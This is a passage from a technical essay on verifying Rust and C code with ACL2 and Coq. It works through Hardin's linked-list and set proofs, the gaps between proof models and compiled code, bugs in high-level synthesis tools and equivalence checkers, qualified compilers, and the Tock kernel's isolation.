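Hardin calls Restricted Algorithmic Rust (RAR) "semantically equivalent" to RAC, so RAR has the same restrictions on pointers, loops and returns. In *High-Assurance Synthesis and Analysis Techniques for Memory-Safe Programming Languages*, Hardin (2024) writes that "RAR has RAC semantics, with Rust syntax." RAR also supports a macro that gives Rust a C-style `for` loop.

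A RAR program can go several ways:

1. Plexi translates it into RAC, one line at a time.
2. The RAC translator turns the result into ACL2 functions, and an engineer proves theorems about them.
3. A C++ compiler can compile the same RAC code for simulation and testing, or a synthesis tool can turn it into a circuit.
4. The standard Rust compiler can compile the original RAR program directly.

Only step 2 produces a theorem. Code from the Rust compiler never passes through Plexi, so if a vehicle runs such code, its trusted base includes the compiler as well as the two translators.

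Nobody has verified Plexi. Hardin built it by rapid prototyping to work "well enough", and planned to look into replacing it with a fully verified translator. In the 2022 paper, he sketches a more ambitious, "aspirational" toolchain with verified compilers, verified translators and a verified library of common data structures. Even in that toolchain, he expects the tool that divides a design between hardware and software to be unverified at first. The reliability of synthesis tools is a separate problem.

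By 2022 he had used the prototype for data structures stored in arrays (including stacks, queues and linked lists), a large part of the cryptography library Monocypher (including its encryption, hashing and public-key functions), and a parser for JSON, a common text format for data. He found the RAR versions about as expressive as his earlier RAC versions and somewhat easier to read, though he admits that this is very subjective.

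### A set with two lists in one array

The 2022 paper's main example is a set that holds up to 256 signed 64-bit integers. It started as a Simulink model in a Collins project, and researchers later used a SPARK version as a challenge problem.

The set consists of two arrays and two indices. The array `avals` holds the values, and `anext` holds, for each slot, the index of the next slot in its list. One list links the used slots, starting at `used_head`, and the other links the free slots, starting at `free_head`. An index of 256, just past the end of the array, marks the end of a list. A single `anext` array can hold both lists, which Hardin calls "the ingenious bit," because each slot belongs to exactly one list and so needs only one link.

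Here is a version with five slots, in which 5 marks the end of a list. The first and last rows follow his diagrams, and the middle row applies his code for addition:

| State | `used_head` | `free_head` | `anext` | `avals` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The set {33, 22} | 1 | 2 | 5, 0, 3, 4, 5 | 22, 33, –, –, – |
| After adding 7 to that set | 2 | 3 | 5, 0, 1, 4, 5 | 22, 33, 7, –, – |
| After deleting 22 from that set instead | 1 | 0 | 2, 5, 3, 4, 5 | –, 33, –, –, – |

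The list of the first set's members starts at slot 1, which holds 33. The link in slot 1 leads to slot 0, which holds 22, and the link in slot 0 is 5, so the list ends there. Adding 7 moves slot 2 from the front of the free list to the front of the used list. Deleting 22 takes more work because the function has to find the slot before it in the list, make that slot's link skip slot 0, and put slot 0 at the front of the free list.

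If the set is full, the addition function `aset_add` returns it unchanged. The result has the same type whether or not the value was added, so a caller that tries to add a 257th value gets no error.

The design fails if the two lists share a slot. Suppose `free_head` were 1 in the first row, the same as `used_head`. Adding 7 would overwrite 33 in slot 1 and link slot 1 to itself. A traversal of the used list would then loop at slot 1 forever and never reach 22. Every index would be in range, so none of Rust's checks would fail.

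### What the theorem about addition covers

To exclude such states, Hardin defines a "good state" for a value v and a set S. It has four conditions:

- S satisfies `arraysetp`, a basic check on its form.
- The heads of the two lists are different.
- The array of values has no duplicates of v.
- The lengths of the two lists add up to 256.

He then gives an example of the theorems he proved. Writing |S| for the length of the used list, it is:

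$$\mathrm{good}(v,S)\ \wedge\ v\in\mathbb{Z}\ \wedge\ |S|<256\ \Longrightarrow\ v\in\mathrm{add}(v,S)$$

ACL2 proved this automatically. To see how, it helps to know two of the rules that ACL2 uses for arrays. They come from Russinoff, in *rtlarr.lisp*, a file in the ACL2 library for hardware arithmetic:

$$\mathrm{read}(i,\mathrm{write}(i,v,A))=v \qquad \mathrm{read}(i,\mathrm{write}(j,v,A))=\mathrm{read}(i,A)\ \text{ if } i\neq j$$

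After an addition, the new value v is in the first slot of the used list. By the first rule, a search that starts there reads v and stops. This argument holds for any number of slots.

The proof for deletion needed human help, which Hardin attributes to the many changes that the deletion function makes. The property is probably also harder to prove, because showing that a value is gone means checking every slot that remains on the used list, whereas an addition can be confirmed at the first slot.

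The theorem about addition concerns only the new value, so a function that discarded the old set and stored only v would satisfy it. This theorem is only a sample, and others may cover the old members.

The definition of a good state is also weaker than the rule that each slot belongs to exactly one list. If the five-slot version has heads 1 and 2 and `anext` is 5, 0, 3, 0, 5, the used list is 1, 0 and the free list is 2, 3, 0. Slot 0 is in both lists and slot 4 is in neither, but the heads still differ and the lengths still add up to five. The basic check doesn't exclude this state either, because a lemma on Hardin's slides shows that replacing `anext` with any array of unsigned 64-bit numbers preserves `arraysetp`.

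Adding 7, 8 and 9 to this set in turn meets the theorem's conditions each time, and each new value is a member immediately afterwards, as the theorem requires. But the third addition overwrites 22. Correct operations that start from a correct empty set should never produce such a state. To prove that, an engineer would need a stronger condition, such as that no slot appears in both lists.

### Why other tools stopped at three and eight slots

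Two teams had already tried automatic tools on the same set. In 2009, engineers at Collins used a model checker, which explores the states that a system can reach. They proved the set correct for up to three slots, but larger sets had too many states to explore. In 2011, researchers at Kansas State University verified the set for up to eight slots using symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and treats each branch as a separate case.

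A rough count shows why the difficulty grows so fast. Any arrangement of n slots into a used list and a free list amounts to putting the slots in some order and cutting that order at one of n + 1 places. The number of arrangements is therefore:

$$(n+1)\cdot n!=(n+1)!$$

That gives 24 arrangements for three slots and 362,880 for eight. For 256 slots the number has 510 digits, before counting the values in the slots. Both tools have to split the problem into cases, though not necessarily one per arrangement. ACL2 avoids the case split by reasoning about an arbitrary slot.

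The comparison is a little unfair to the older tools. They were more than a decade old by 2022, and they proved properties automatically once someone had written them down. Hardin acknowledges that the ACL2 proofs took a fair amount of human labour, though he expects similar data structures to take less.

He had already verified this set in ACL2 in 2013. That version ran faster, but he had to write the ACL2 model by hand, so nothing connected it to code that an ordinary developer might write. The newer approach produces the model from the program.

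### Dancing Links

The 2023 paper verifies a circular doubly linked list, or ring, in which each node links to the next and previous nodes. The paper includes a technique that the computer scientist Donald Knuth calls Dancing Links and uses for exact cover problems, such as choosing rows from a table of zeros and ones so that every column of the chosen rows adds up to one. Sudoku is an extended version of this problem.

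Knuth's algorithm makes a choice, removes the options that the choice excludes, and continues. If it gets stuck, it goes back and restores them, so it removes and restores nodes constantly. In Dancing Links, a removed node keeps its links, which a careful programmer would normally clear, and the algorithm uses them to put the node back in the same place.

Here is a condensed version of the data structure and the removal function from Hardin's 2023 paper. It shortens some names and merges three nested tests into one:

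```rust
const MAX_NODES: usize = 8191;

#[derive(Copy, Clone)]
struct Node {
    val: i64,
    alloc: u2,        // 2 = free, 3 = allocated
    next: usize,      // index of the next node
    prev: usize,      // index of the previous node
}

#[derive(Copy, Clone)]
struct CDLL {
    nodeArr: [Node; MAX_NODES],
    nodeHd: usize,    // index of the head
    nodeCount: usize,
}

fn CDLL_remove(n: usize, mut list: CDLL) -> CDLL {
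    // refuse if n is out of range or the head, or if nodes are too few
    if n >= MAX_NODES || n == list.nodeHd || list.nodeCount < 3 {
        return list;
    } else {
        let after = list.nodeArr[n].next;
        let before = list.nodeArr[n].prev;
        list.nodeArr[before].next = after;
        list.nodeArr[after].prev = before;
        list.nodeCount -= 1;
        return list;
    }
}
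```

`usize` is Rust's unsigned integer type for array indices. Rust has no built-in two-bit integer, so `u2` must be defined elsewhere. The limit of 8,191 nodes is arbitrary, according to a comment in Hardin's 2024 slides.

The function `CDLL_restore` reads the same two links from node n and reverses the changes:

```rust
list.nodeArr[before].next = n;
list.nodeArr[after].prev = n;
list.nodeCount += 1;
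```

It does nothing if n is out of range or is the head, if the list has fewer than two nodes, or if the list is full.

Hardin sets `alloc` to 2 for a free node and 3 for an allocated one to suit the prover. The translated records omit zeros, so a node whose fields were all zero would vanish from the array, and the array would seem shorter. The nonzero `alloc` values ensure that no node is ever entirely zero.

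The whole data structure takes more than 700 lines of Rust, which become 890 lines of ACL2. He proved roughly 160 theorems about it, covering operations such as adding or deleting at either end and finding the nth element. ACL2 found these proofs automatically, although a person had to decide which theorems and lemmas to state.

### The theorem about removing and restoring

The main theorem about Dancing Links is that restoring a node immediately after removing it gives back the original list L:

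$$\mathrm{restore}(n,\mathrm{remove}(n,L))=L$$

This is much stronger than the theorem about adding to a set. It covers the count and every value and link in the list, so a function that damaged an unrelated node would violate it.

The theorem has four hypotheses:

- L satisfies `cdllp`. The head is an index from 0 to 8,190, the count is from 0 to 8,191, and the array contains exactly 8,191 well-formed nodes.
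- Node n satisfies `good-nodep`, which Hardin describes as "various well-formedness predicates." They concern the node's two links.
- Node n is not the head.
- The count is at least three.

The last hypothesis is essential but easy to overlook. Suppose the ring has only two nodes, the head and node 1. A call to remove node 1 does nothing, because the count is below three. But a call to restore node 1 is allowed when the count is two, and it rewrites the existing links and raises the count to three. A program that correctly follows each call to remove with a call to restore would therefore end up with two nodes and a count of three.

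When the hypotheses hold, the theorem also covers nested calls, which Knuth's algorithm needs. Suppose a program removes node a and then node b. By the theorem, restoring b first gives back the list without a, and then restoring a gives back the original list.

The order in which nodes are restored matters. Suppose a ring has five nodes numbered 0 to 4, with node 0 as the head, and the program removes node 2 and then node 3. If it restores node 2 first, node 2's old `next` link leads to node 3, which should still be out of the list. Following the `next` links now visits all five nodes, following the `prev` links visits only nodes 0, 4 and 1, and the count is four. Each call is legal, and Rust accepts the program.

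### Removing the same node twice

A simpler mistake is to remove one node twice. This could happen if two parts of a vehicle's software each decide that a task is finished and remove it from a list. In the five-node ring, the code gives these results:

| Call | Nodes still linked | `nodeCount` |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| Remove 2 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Remove 2 again | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 3 |
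| Remove 3 | 0, 1, 4 | 2 |
| Remove 4 | 0, 1, 4 | 2 |

Node 2 still has its old links to nodes 1 and 3, so the second call writes the same links again, which changes nothing, but it also subtracts one from the count. The ring now has four linked nodes and a count of three. When the program later tries to remove node 4, three nodes remain but the count is two, so the function does not remove it. If the nodes were tasks, the vehicle would still have task 4 on its list after the program had tried to cancel it.

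The Rust compiler accepts this code, and nothing panics when it runs. All the types match, every index is in range, and there are no references that could outlive their data. Checking the `alloc` field wouldn't catch the error, because `CDLL_remove` doesn't change that field and node 2 is still marked as allocated.

The theorem doesn't cover this case. Let L be the list after the first removal, with four linked nodes and a count of four. If the theorem applied to node 2 in L, removing and restoring the node would give L back, but the result has five linked nodes. ACL2 proved the theorem, so one of its hypotheses must be false here. The three hypotheses other than `good-nodep` hold, so `good-nodep` must exclude a node that is no longer linked.

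The faulty list still satisfies `cdllp`, which checks that the count is between 0 and 8,191 but not that it equals the number of nodes in the ring. A theorem that assumed only `cdllp` about the list would also apply to the faulty list, so it couldn't prove that the count was right.

An engineer could fix the function by adding a test so that it returns the list unchanged unless `nodeArr[before].next` equals n, or could prove that callers never remove a node twice. Verus would require that proof at each call from verified code, but proving a theorem in ACL2 doesn't check the callers. Someone has to translate the calling code too and prove that it meets the theorem's hypotheses. If an AI wrote the calling code and nobody did this, the program could miscount its tasks even though the list is fully verified.

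### Where the ACL2 model and the Rust program differ

Even a theorem with the right hypotheses is about the ACL2 functions, and these don't always behave like the Rust program. The line in `CDLL_restore` that adds one to the count becomes this expression in Hardin's printed translation:

```lisp
(+ (AG 'NODECOUNT CDOBJ) 1)
```

`AG` reads a field or an array entry. The plus sign is ACL2's addition, which has no upper limit. The translation of `add8`, Arm's saturating adder, truncated each sum to the width of its register, but this one does not truncate the sum to the width of a `usize`. This choice goes back to MASC, where O'Leary and Russinoff treated plain integers as unbounded and expected programs to use them only for small numbers.

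For this list the difference is harmless, because `CDLL_restore` does nothing when the list is full and the count stays below 8,192. But the JSON parser and other programs that check messages handle numbers from outside. Suppose a message filter written in RAR rejects a field if `start + len > SIZE`, where SIZE is 1,000. If an attacker sends a start of 10 and a length of 4,294,967,291, the true sum is 4,294,967,301, and the ACL2 model rejects the field because the sum exceeds 1,000. On a 32-bit processor, where a `usize` has 32 bits, a release build of the Rust program wraps the sum around to 5 and accepts the field. So an engineer could prove in ACL2 that the filter never accepts a field that is too long, even though the program on the vehicle would accept this one.

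Arrays also behave differently in ACL2 and Rust. In Russinoff's ACL2 definitions, reading a missing array index returns 0, and writing a nonzero value to one adds an entry. Rust panics in both cases. `CDLL_remove` checks that n is in range but doesn't check the links it reads from node n. If a fault elsewhere had set that node's `next` link to 9,000, the Rust program would panic when it tried to write to node 9,000, but the ACL2 function would add an entry for that node and continue. A later read of a missing link would return 0, which is also the index of a real node.

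| Operation | ACL2 model | Rust, development build | Rust, release build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A `usize` sum that is too large | Exact sum | Panic | Wraps around |
| Subtracting 1 from a `usize` of 0 | −1 | Panic | Largest `usize` |
| Reading outside an array | 0 | Panic | Panic |
| Writing a nonzero value outside an array | Adds an entry | Panic | Panic |

The table assumes the default build settings. The C++ version adds another possibility, because reading outside an ordinary array is undefined behaviour. One source text can therefore lead to three programs whose behaviour differs only on bad inputs.

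ACL2 can close these gaps if someone states the right theorems. For the list, an engineer would prove that every link is below 8,191 and stays below it after each operation. The length condition in `cdllp` helps, because an array with an extra entry would fail it. For the filter, the engineer would prove that every sum fits in the processor's `usize`. Verus requires the proof about sums by default, whereas an engineer using RAR has to remember to state the theorem.

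### How little ownership does here

These proofs depend very little on Rust's ownership rules. Verus and Aeneas use those rules to establish that two references can't change the same value unexpectedly, but the functions that Hardin prints have no references. Like RAC functions, they receive a copy of the whole list and return a new one, so no other part of the program can change the list while they run.

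The links in the list are ordinary numbers, which the compiler doesn't connect with the nodes they stand for. Hardin chose them partly because Rust's ownership rules make circular structures difficult to build. But a program can keep the index of a removed node indefinitely, and the double removal depends on such an index. Two parts of a program can also use the same index to change the same node.

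RAR even switches off an ownership check that would be useful. The line `#[derive(Copy, Clone)]` tells Rust to copy a list where it would otherwise move it. Consider a program that should remove nodes 2 and 3:

```rust
let first = CDLL_remove(2, list);
let second = CDLL_remove(3, list);   // should be first, not list
```

The second call starts from the old list, so `second` still contains node 2. Without `Copy`, the first call would have moved `list`, and the compiler would have rejected its use on the next line. With `Copy`, the compiler at most warns that `first` is unused, and only if the program doesn't use `first` elsewhere.

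Hardin makes a strong case for Rust over C and C++. He says that its better type safety, far better memory safety and lack of arbitrary pointer arithmetic remove the sources of 80 percent of the security flaws in C and C++. He adds that the syntax is familiar to C programmers and that compiled Rust is fast and uses little energy. In his 2024 talk, he also notes that a Rust development environment has been certified under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, and IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial electronics.

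Most of the memory-safety advantages are over full C, though. A RAC program has no pointers to misuse and no memory to free, so moving from RAC to RAR gains less. The move is still worthwhile because compiled Rust panics at a bad array index, where C++ might read or overwrite other memory, and the Rust compiler rejects programs that might read a variable before assigning it. RAR code can also be part of a larger Rust program, where ownership protects the surrounding code.

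Removing `Copy` from the list would bring back the check on outdated versions, but the code would need changes. In the set example, `aset_add` passes the set to a function that looks for the new value, then keeps using the set. Rust allows this only because the set is copied. Without copying, every function that only reads a set or a list would have to take it by reference, which RAC doesn't support, or return it along with its answer.

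## From verified source to circuits and machine code

A correct theorem about a motor controller's Rust source code may not hold for the machine code or circuit that controls the motor, even if the ACL2 model matches the Rust program exactly. A compiler produces the machine code, or a high-level synthesis (HLS) tool produces the circuit, and a mistake in either tool can introduce behavior that the theorem rules out.

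### What a synthesis tool decides

A C or Rust program specifies the results of a computation but not its timing. Hardin gives clocking as an example of the details a synthesis tool fills in. A circuit keeps values in registers that update on clock ticks, so the tool has to decide which operations happen between which ticks.

Consider a controller that computes `a*b + c*d`. The tool could build two multipliers and an adder and finish in one clock cycle, but the signals would then have to pass through a multiplier and the adder before the next tick, so the clock would have to be slow. Or it could build one multiplier and use it twice:

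| Cycle | Multiplier | Adder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = a × b | idle |
| 2 | q = c × d | idle |
| 3 | idle | result = p + q |

Assigning operations to cycles is called scheduling, and reusing the multiplier is called resource sharing. The second circuit is smaller and its clock can run faster, but it needs registers for p and q and control logic to feed the multiplier the right inputs in each cycle. If the tool mistakenly used one register for both products, the circuit would return 2cd. The source code has no cycles or registers, so a proof about it can't detect this mistake.

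A proof about the source program rules out mistakes in the source, but it doesn't extend to the circuit unless someone also has evidence that the synthesis tool translates the source correctly. *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis* (2013) says that bugs in the tool make verification of the source program "useless," which overstates the problem a little.

### Random programs in four synthesis tools

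Herklotz, Du and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of High-Level Synthesis Tools* (2021), collected such evidence by random testing. They used Csmith, which generates random C programs, and limited it to features that all the tools supported, excluding pointers, unions and floating-point numbers. They had it generate more `if` statements and fewer loops, which slow simulation. They also added random directives, which tell a synthesis tool to apply optimisations such as unrolling a loop or overlapping its iterations.

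Each program ends by combining all its variables into one number, so an error anywhere is likely to change the output. Herklotz and colleagues ran every program on a processor, using the ordinary compiler GCC, and compared the output with a simulation of the synthesised circuit. A program failed if the tool crashed or the outputs differed. For some of the failures, they cut the program down until they could isolate a bug:

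| Tool | Failures in 6,700 programs | Bugs isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Bambu | 918 (13.7%) | 2 wrong circuits |
| LegUp | 167 (2.5%) | 1 wrong circuit, 2 crashes |
| Vivado HLS | 83 (1.2%) | 2 wrong circuits |
| Intel HLS Compiler | 26 (0.4%) | 1 wrong circuit |

The failure rates are a poor guide to which tool is best, because one bug can cause many failures. Bambu's failures fell from 918 to 17 after its developers fixed a single bug. Intel's compiler had the fewest failures but ran out of time on 540 programs, which the study didn't count as failures.

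A crash wastes an engineer's time, but a wrong circuit could end up in a vehicle. This is the core of the program that exposed one of the bugs in Vivado:

```c
unsigned int x = 0x1194D7FF;
int arr[6] = {1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1};
for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++)
    x = x >> arr[i];
```

It divides x by four, discarding the remainder, by shifting x right one bit twice. The correct result is 73,741,823, but Vivado's circuit dropped one bit and returned 6,632,959. Xilinx, the maker of Vivado, confirmed the bug.

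The other errors were just as hard to foresee. Bambu produced a circuit that returned 0 instead of 256, but only if the program incremented an unrelated variable. Intel's compiler produced a circuit that returned 0 instead of 2. Herklotz and colleagues suggest that the compiler may have ignored an assignment, though that error alone would have given 1.

These bugs might be rare in practice, since people don't write programs like Csmith's, and the study doesn't estimate how often ordinary designs would trigger them. But the Vivado program needs only a short loop, an array and a shift, all of which RAC and RAR allow. Restricting the language makes the proof easier, but it doesn't make the synthesis tool reliable. This matters for Hardin's project, since he can generate code for Vivado HLS. It also matters for motor control, where Herklotz and colleagues cite a 2020 white paper from LegUp's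 makers on moving a motor controller from a microcontroller to a circuit.

A newer version of a tool can fail on programs that an older version handled correctly. Of 3,645 programs, 62 failed in the 2018 version of Vivado, and fewer failed in each of two 2019 versions. But some that failed in the 2018 version passed in the first 2019 version and failed again in the second.

Later studies have found similar problems in the next step, logic synthesis, which turns RTL code into gates. *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) reports 16 bugs, 12 of them confirmed by the toolmakers' support staff. Zeng, Xu and colleagues found 18 bugs in logic synthesis and simulation tools in three months (*Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound*, 2025). *HLSTester* (2025) uses language models to help find inputs for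 which a C program behaves differently on a processor and as a circuit.

Language models also prepare code for synthesis. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes a system that rewrites ordinary C to remove pointers and dynamic memory allocation, and others that insert directives for speed. Each rewrite could change the program's behaviour, and a proof about the original doesn't cover the rewritten version. Tucker (2025) works on proofs for such rewrites in *Formal Verification of Source-to-Source Transformations for High-Level Synthesis*.

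These systems start from C or C++, so Rust code would first have to go through a translator such as Hardin's Plexi. Arafat and Nagy warn in *TeTRIS* that translators between programming languages sometimes produce code that runs but behaves in subtly incorrect ways.

### Vericert, a synthesis tool with a proof

In *Formal Verification of High-Level Synthesis*, Herklotz, Pollard and colleagues (2021) proved the correctness of Vericert, a tool that translates C into Verilog. Its first stages come from CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in the theorem prover Coq. The team wrote the remaining stages and proved those correct in Coq as well. The work took about 18 person-months, 15 of them on the proofs.

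For every C program C, Verilog design V and behaviour B, the theorem is:

$$\mathrm{HLS}(C)=\mathrm{OK}(V)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{Safe}(C)\ \Longrightarrow\ (V\Downarrow B\ \Longrightarrow\ C\Downarrow B)$$

Vericert may refuse to translate a C program. If it does translate the program into Verilog, and the program has no undefined behaviour, then anything the circuit does is something the program would do. This means that when the circuit signals that it has finished, its output is the value the program returns.

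For each stage of the translation, the proof shows that whenever the old version of the program takes a step, the new version can take one or more steps to reach a matching state, with the same values in its registers and memory. Together, these results show that the circuit can do whatever the program does. The theorem requires the converse, that the program can do whatever the circuit does. This follows because the circuit is deterministic, so its only possible behaviour is the program's.

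Memory was the hardest part. CompCert treats memory as unlimited and addresses it by the byte, while the circuit has a fixed array of 32-bit words. Reading and writing memory took up 1,189 of the 3,069 lines of proof for the main stage.

Vericert accepts loops, branches, local arrays, structures and function calls, which it expands in place. It rejects recursion, floating-point numbers, global variables and integers that aren't 32 bits wide. The integer restriction excludes the 8-bit lanes of `add8` and the 64-bit values in Hardin's linked list. Vericert would accept a C version of `limit_speed`, since it only compares and negates signed 32-bit integers.

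But the theorem would not cover a limiter that receives requests from outside. It applies only to programs whose main function takes no arguments, and Vericert doesn't support input or output during a run, so the programs it covers always compute the same answer. Herklotz and colleagues state that Vericert also translates programs with arguments appropriately. This is plausible because the same translation handles them, but they have not proved it.

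Herklotz and colleagues also tested Vericert on 155,267 random programs. It rejected about 74 percent, mostly because they used unsupported features, and 26 percent ran correctly. The other 39 programs produced wrong results, which the theorem should have made impossible. The cause was the last step, which prints the finished design as Verilog text and has no proof. It printed `!` where it should have printed `~`. For the number 5, `~` flips every bit and gives −6, while `!` gives 0. After they fixed this, every program that had compiled passed. They count only the formal definitions of C and Verilog as parts of the tool that users must trust, but these failures show that users must also trust the printing step.

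The first version of Vericert produced slow circuits because it performed only one operation per clock cycle and squeezed each division into a single cycle. Herklotz and Wickerson (2024), in *Hyperblock Scheduling for Verified High-Level Synthesis*, added a scheduler that groups operations, which made the circuits 2.1 times faster. On a standard set of numerical programs, the costs were:

| Version | Compared with | Run time | Area |
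|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | LegUp, optimised | 27× (2× without division) | 1.1× |
| 2024 | Bambu, default settings | 3.6× | 1.7× |
| 2024 | Bambu, most optimisations off | 1.57× | 1.2× |

Most of the remaining difference comes from missing optimisations, and adding each one takes more proof work. The scheduler and related changes tripled the size of the Coq code. A motor controller that needs a new value every millisecond might tolerate a circuit that takes 3.6 times as long, but a vision system might not.

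The theorem doesn't cover speed, though. If signals take longer than a clock cycle to get through the logic, the circuit can store a wrong value even though the Verilog is correct. Vericert has to predict these delays, and a version with a simpler scheduler missed its target of 100 MHz on one program. Other tools then turn the Verilog into gates and lay them out on a chip. Herklotz and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are unverified, and hope that a logic synthesis tool that Andreas Lööw has proved correct will eventually help.

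### Checking each output instead

The 2024 scheduler itself has no proof. Herklotz and Wickerson wrote it in ordinary code, and a separate program, the validator, checks every schedule that it produces. This approach is called translation validation. Suppose the source contains these three lines:

```c
r  = r1 * r2;
r  = r + r3;
r5 = r + r4;
```

The validator expresses each variable's final value as a formula in the starting values, so r5 is r1·r2 + r3 + r4. If a faulty scheduler swapped the last two lines, r5 would be r1·r2 + r4, and Vericert would reject the schedule because the formulas differ. Branches make the comparison harder, so the validator also uses a solver for logical conditions.

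Herklotz and Wickerson proved in Coq that any schedule the validator accepts preserves the program's behaviour. This proof is enough for a full guarantee, even if the scheduler has many bugs. They can also improve the scheduler without changing the proof, whose size depends on the validator.

Commercial tools use the same idea on a larger scale. Catapult, an HLS tool from Mentor, produces a circuit only if it can prove that the circuit is equivalent to the source. This check must run again after each change, and experts may have to adjust the C code several times before it succeeds. Verification Academy's *Formal Verification of Synthesizable C++/SystemC Designs* adds that engineers have trouble tracing errors in generated RTL back to the source.

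The checkers also have bugs. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial equivalence checkers and found 16 bugs, including nine that caused a checker to declare two different designs equivalent. The results don't identify the products, but the introduction lists SLEC, the checker that Arm uses, among its examples.

One of these bugs made the checker get a number's sign wrong. The test program stored −1 in a one-bit signed register and extracted the bit, which is 1. It then converted this to a 16-bit number with eight fractional bits. The correct result was 1, but the checker treated it as −1. When Pardalos and colleagues gave the checker a circuit that always output −1, it reported that the program and circuit were equivalent. If the number were a motor's speed, a controller that should drive the motor forward would have passed the check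 while driving it in reverse.

Even so, an unproved checker makes a wrong circuit much less likely to get through, because the synthesis tool would have to make a mistake that the checker misses. This protection is weaker if the two tools share code, such as the C parser, since both could then misread the program in the same way.

A verifier can also produce evidence that a more trustworthy program can check. Wils and Jacobs (2021), in *Certifying C program correctness with respect to CompCert with VeriFast*, extended the verifier VeriFast so that each successful run produces a proof that Coq can check. If Coq accepts the proof, the user no longer has to trust VeriFast. The proof uses CompCert's definition of C, so it can be combined with CompCert's proof of correct compilation.

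### Proved and qualified compilers

The same problem arises in software, though ordinary compilers get far more use than synthesis tools. The standard Rust compiler has no correctness proof. It normally produces machine code using LLVM, a large set of compiler components that many languages share. Csmith's developers used it to find more than 300 bugs in GCC and LLVM, according to Herklotz and colleagues, although bugs in both have since become much harder to find this way.

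The correctness theorem for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Coq, means that properties of the C source also hold for the machine code. *QED at Large* (2020) describes tools that use the theorem to prove properties of C programs down to the machine code. According to *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015), CompCert took three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. When Csmith's developers tested it, they found only a handful of bugs, all in parts without a proof.

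Hardin's code can't take this route directly, because Plexi outputs C++ with special integer types and CompCert compiles C. Someone would have to write another translator and justify trusting it.

CakeML is a similar compiler for a dialect of ML, a functional language, and other projects reuse its proofs. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) builds on CakeML to compile Dafny, a language with contracts much like those in Verus. The project also proves that the component that turns contracts into logical formulas is correct. In Verus, that component is part of the trusted base.

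Rust developers who need assurance today can buy Ferrocene, a qualified version of the standard Rust compiler for safety-critical work, from the German company Ferrous Systems. Qualification is a judgement that a tool is suitable for such work, based on tests and on how its makers develop and maintain it. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene update* describes the process as qualifying the compiler against a written specification of the language. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, assessed the compiler.

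Ferrocene also includes part of `core`, the library that all other Rust libraries depend on. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.05.0 now available!* gives these levels for the May 2026 release:

| Standard | Strictest level | Compiler | Part of `core` |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | ASIL D | ASIL D | ASIL B |
| IEC 61508 (industrial systems) | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| IEC 62304 (medical software) | Class C | Class C | not listed |

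The evidence for the library is weaker than for the compiler. A team writing brake software at ASIL D could use the compiler as it stands, but would need further evidence for any functions it uses from `core`. For aircraft, Ferrous Systems offers to support certification up to level C of DO-178C, two levels below the strictest. Level C may not be enough for the most critical parts of the autonomous aircraft Hardin has in mind.

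Qualification doesn't rule out compiler bugs. Ferrous Systems promises to fix any that customers find or to explain how to work around them, which is useful to a company with a long-lived product. CompCert's theorem, by contrast, covers every program it compiles, including untested ones.

Cargo isn't qualified, so Ferrous Systems suggests calling the compiler from a simple script. The script must set the compiler options that Cargo would normally supply, including whether to check for integer overflow.

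The May release can also warn programmers when they use library functions outside the certified part. The announcement gives the example of a function that adds up a list of numbers, panics if the total is even, and otherwise tries to convert it to a digit. The addition could overflow, and a controller that panicked on every even total would be useless, but the warning is only about the conversion function, which isn't certified.

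## Bugs in the Tock kernel that Rust did not prevent

A verified speed limiter usually shares its processor with other software, and an operating system has to stop that software from overwriting the limiter's memory. Tock is an operating system for microcontrollers, the single-chip computers that control devices such as motors. Its kernel, the part with full control of the machine, is written in Rust. When a team tried to prove that the kernel isolates applications from each other, they found seven bugs, six of which broke that isolation.

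Tock began as a university project for city sensors. It now runs on tens of millions of devices, according to *Tock* (Schuermann, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Outside universities, it is used mainly in security chips, which store keys and check that a laptop or server starts with unmodified software. Some car and space systems also run it.

### How Tock separates drivers and applications

Tock typically runs on computers with about 100 kilobytes of working memory and no hardware for virtual memory, which laptops use to give each program its own address space. Tock relies on two other kinds of protection.

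Tock's drivers run inside the kernel, and Rust separates them. Most of them are capsules, which must be written in safe Rust. A capsule can't write to an arbitrary memory address, so it can reach only its own data and the functions that the rest of the kernel gives it. The compiler checks this in advance, so it adds almost no overhead at run time.

Applications can be written in any language, including C, so the Rust compiler can't check them. Tock separates them with a memory protection unit (MPU), a circuit that compares every memory access with a short list of regions. Each region has a start address, a size and permissions. Before an application runs, the kernel loads that application's list into the MPU and switches the processor to unprivileged mode, which stops the application from changing the list.

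The code that does this is part of the core kernel, which is allowed to use unsafe Rust. Tock now declares its MPU interface as an `unsafe trait`, so anyone who implements it must vouch for properties that the compiler can't check.

Suppose a vehicle runs the verified speed limiter as one application and a route planner, written in C by an AI, as another. The planner can't change the stored limit of 100, whatever mistakes it contains, unless the separation between the two applications fails. It could then corrupt the limit, just as a faulty device driver that uses unsafe Rust could.

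Tock's interface with applications has also allowed violations of Rust's rules. An application can share a piece of its memory with a driver by passing the kernel an address and a length. Schuermann and colleagues report that an application could share the same memory twice, which gave a driver two mutable references to it. Rust forbids this, but the compiler could not prevent it because it had no access to the application's code. Checking for overlaps at run time would have been too slow, so Tock's developers switched to a reference type that allows the memory's contents to change unexpectedly.

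### The TickTock study

Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues (2025) used Flux to verify that TickTock, their modified copy of Tock, keeps applications separate. They proved that each application can access its own code, stack, data and heap, and no other memory.

In Flux's notation, the type `i32{x: x % 2 == 0}` contains only the even 32-bit integers. A programmer can also attach a condition, called an invariant, to a data structure, and Flux checks that the invariant holds wherever the program creates or changes the structure.

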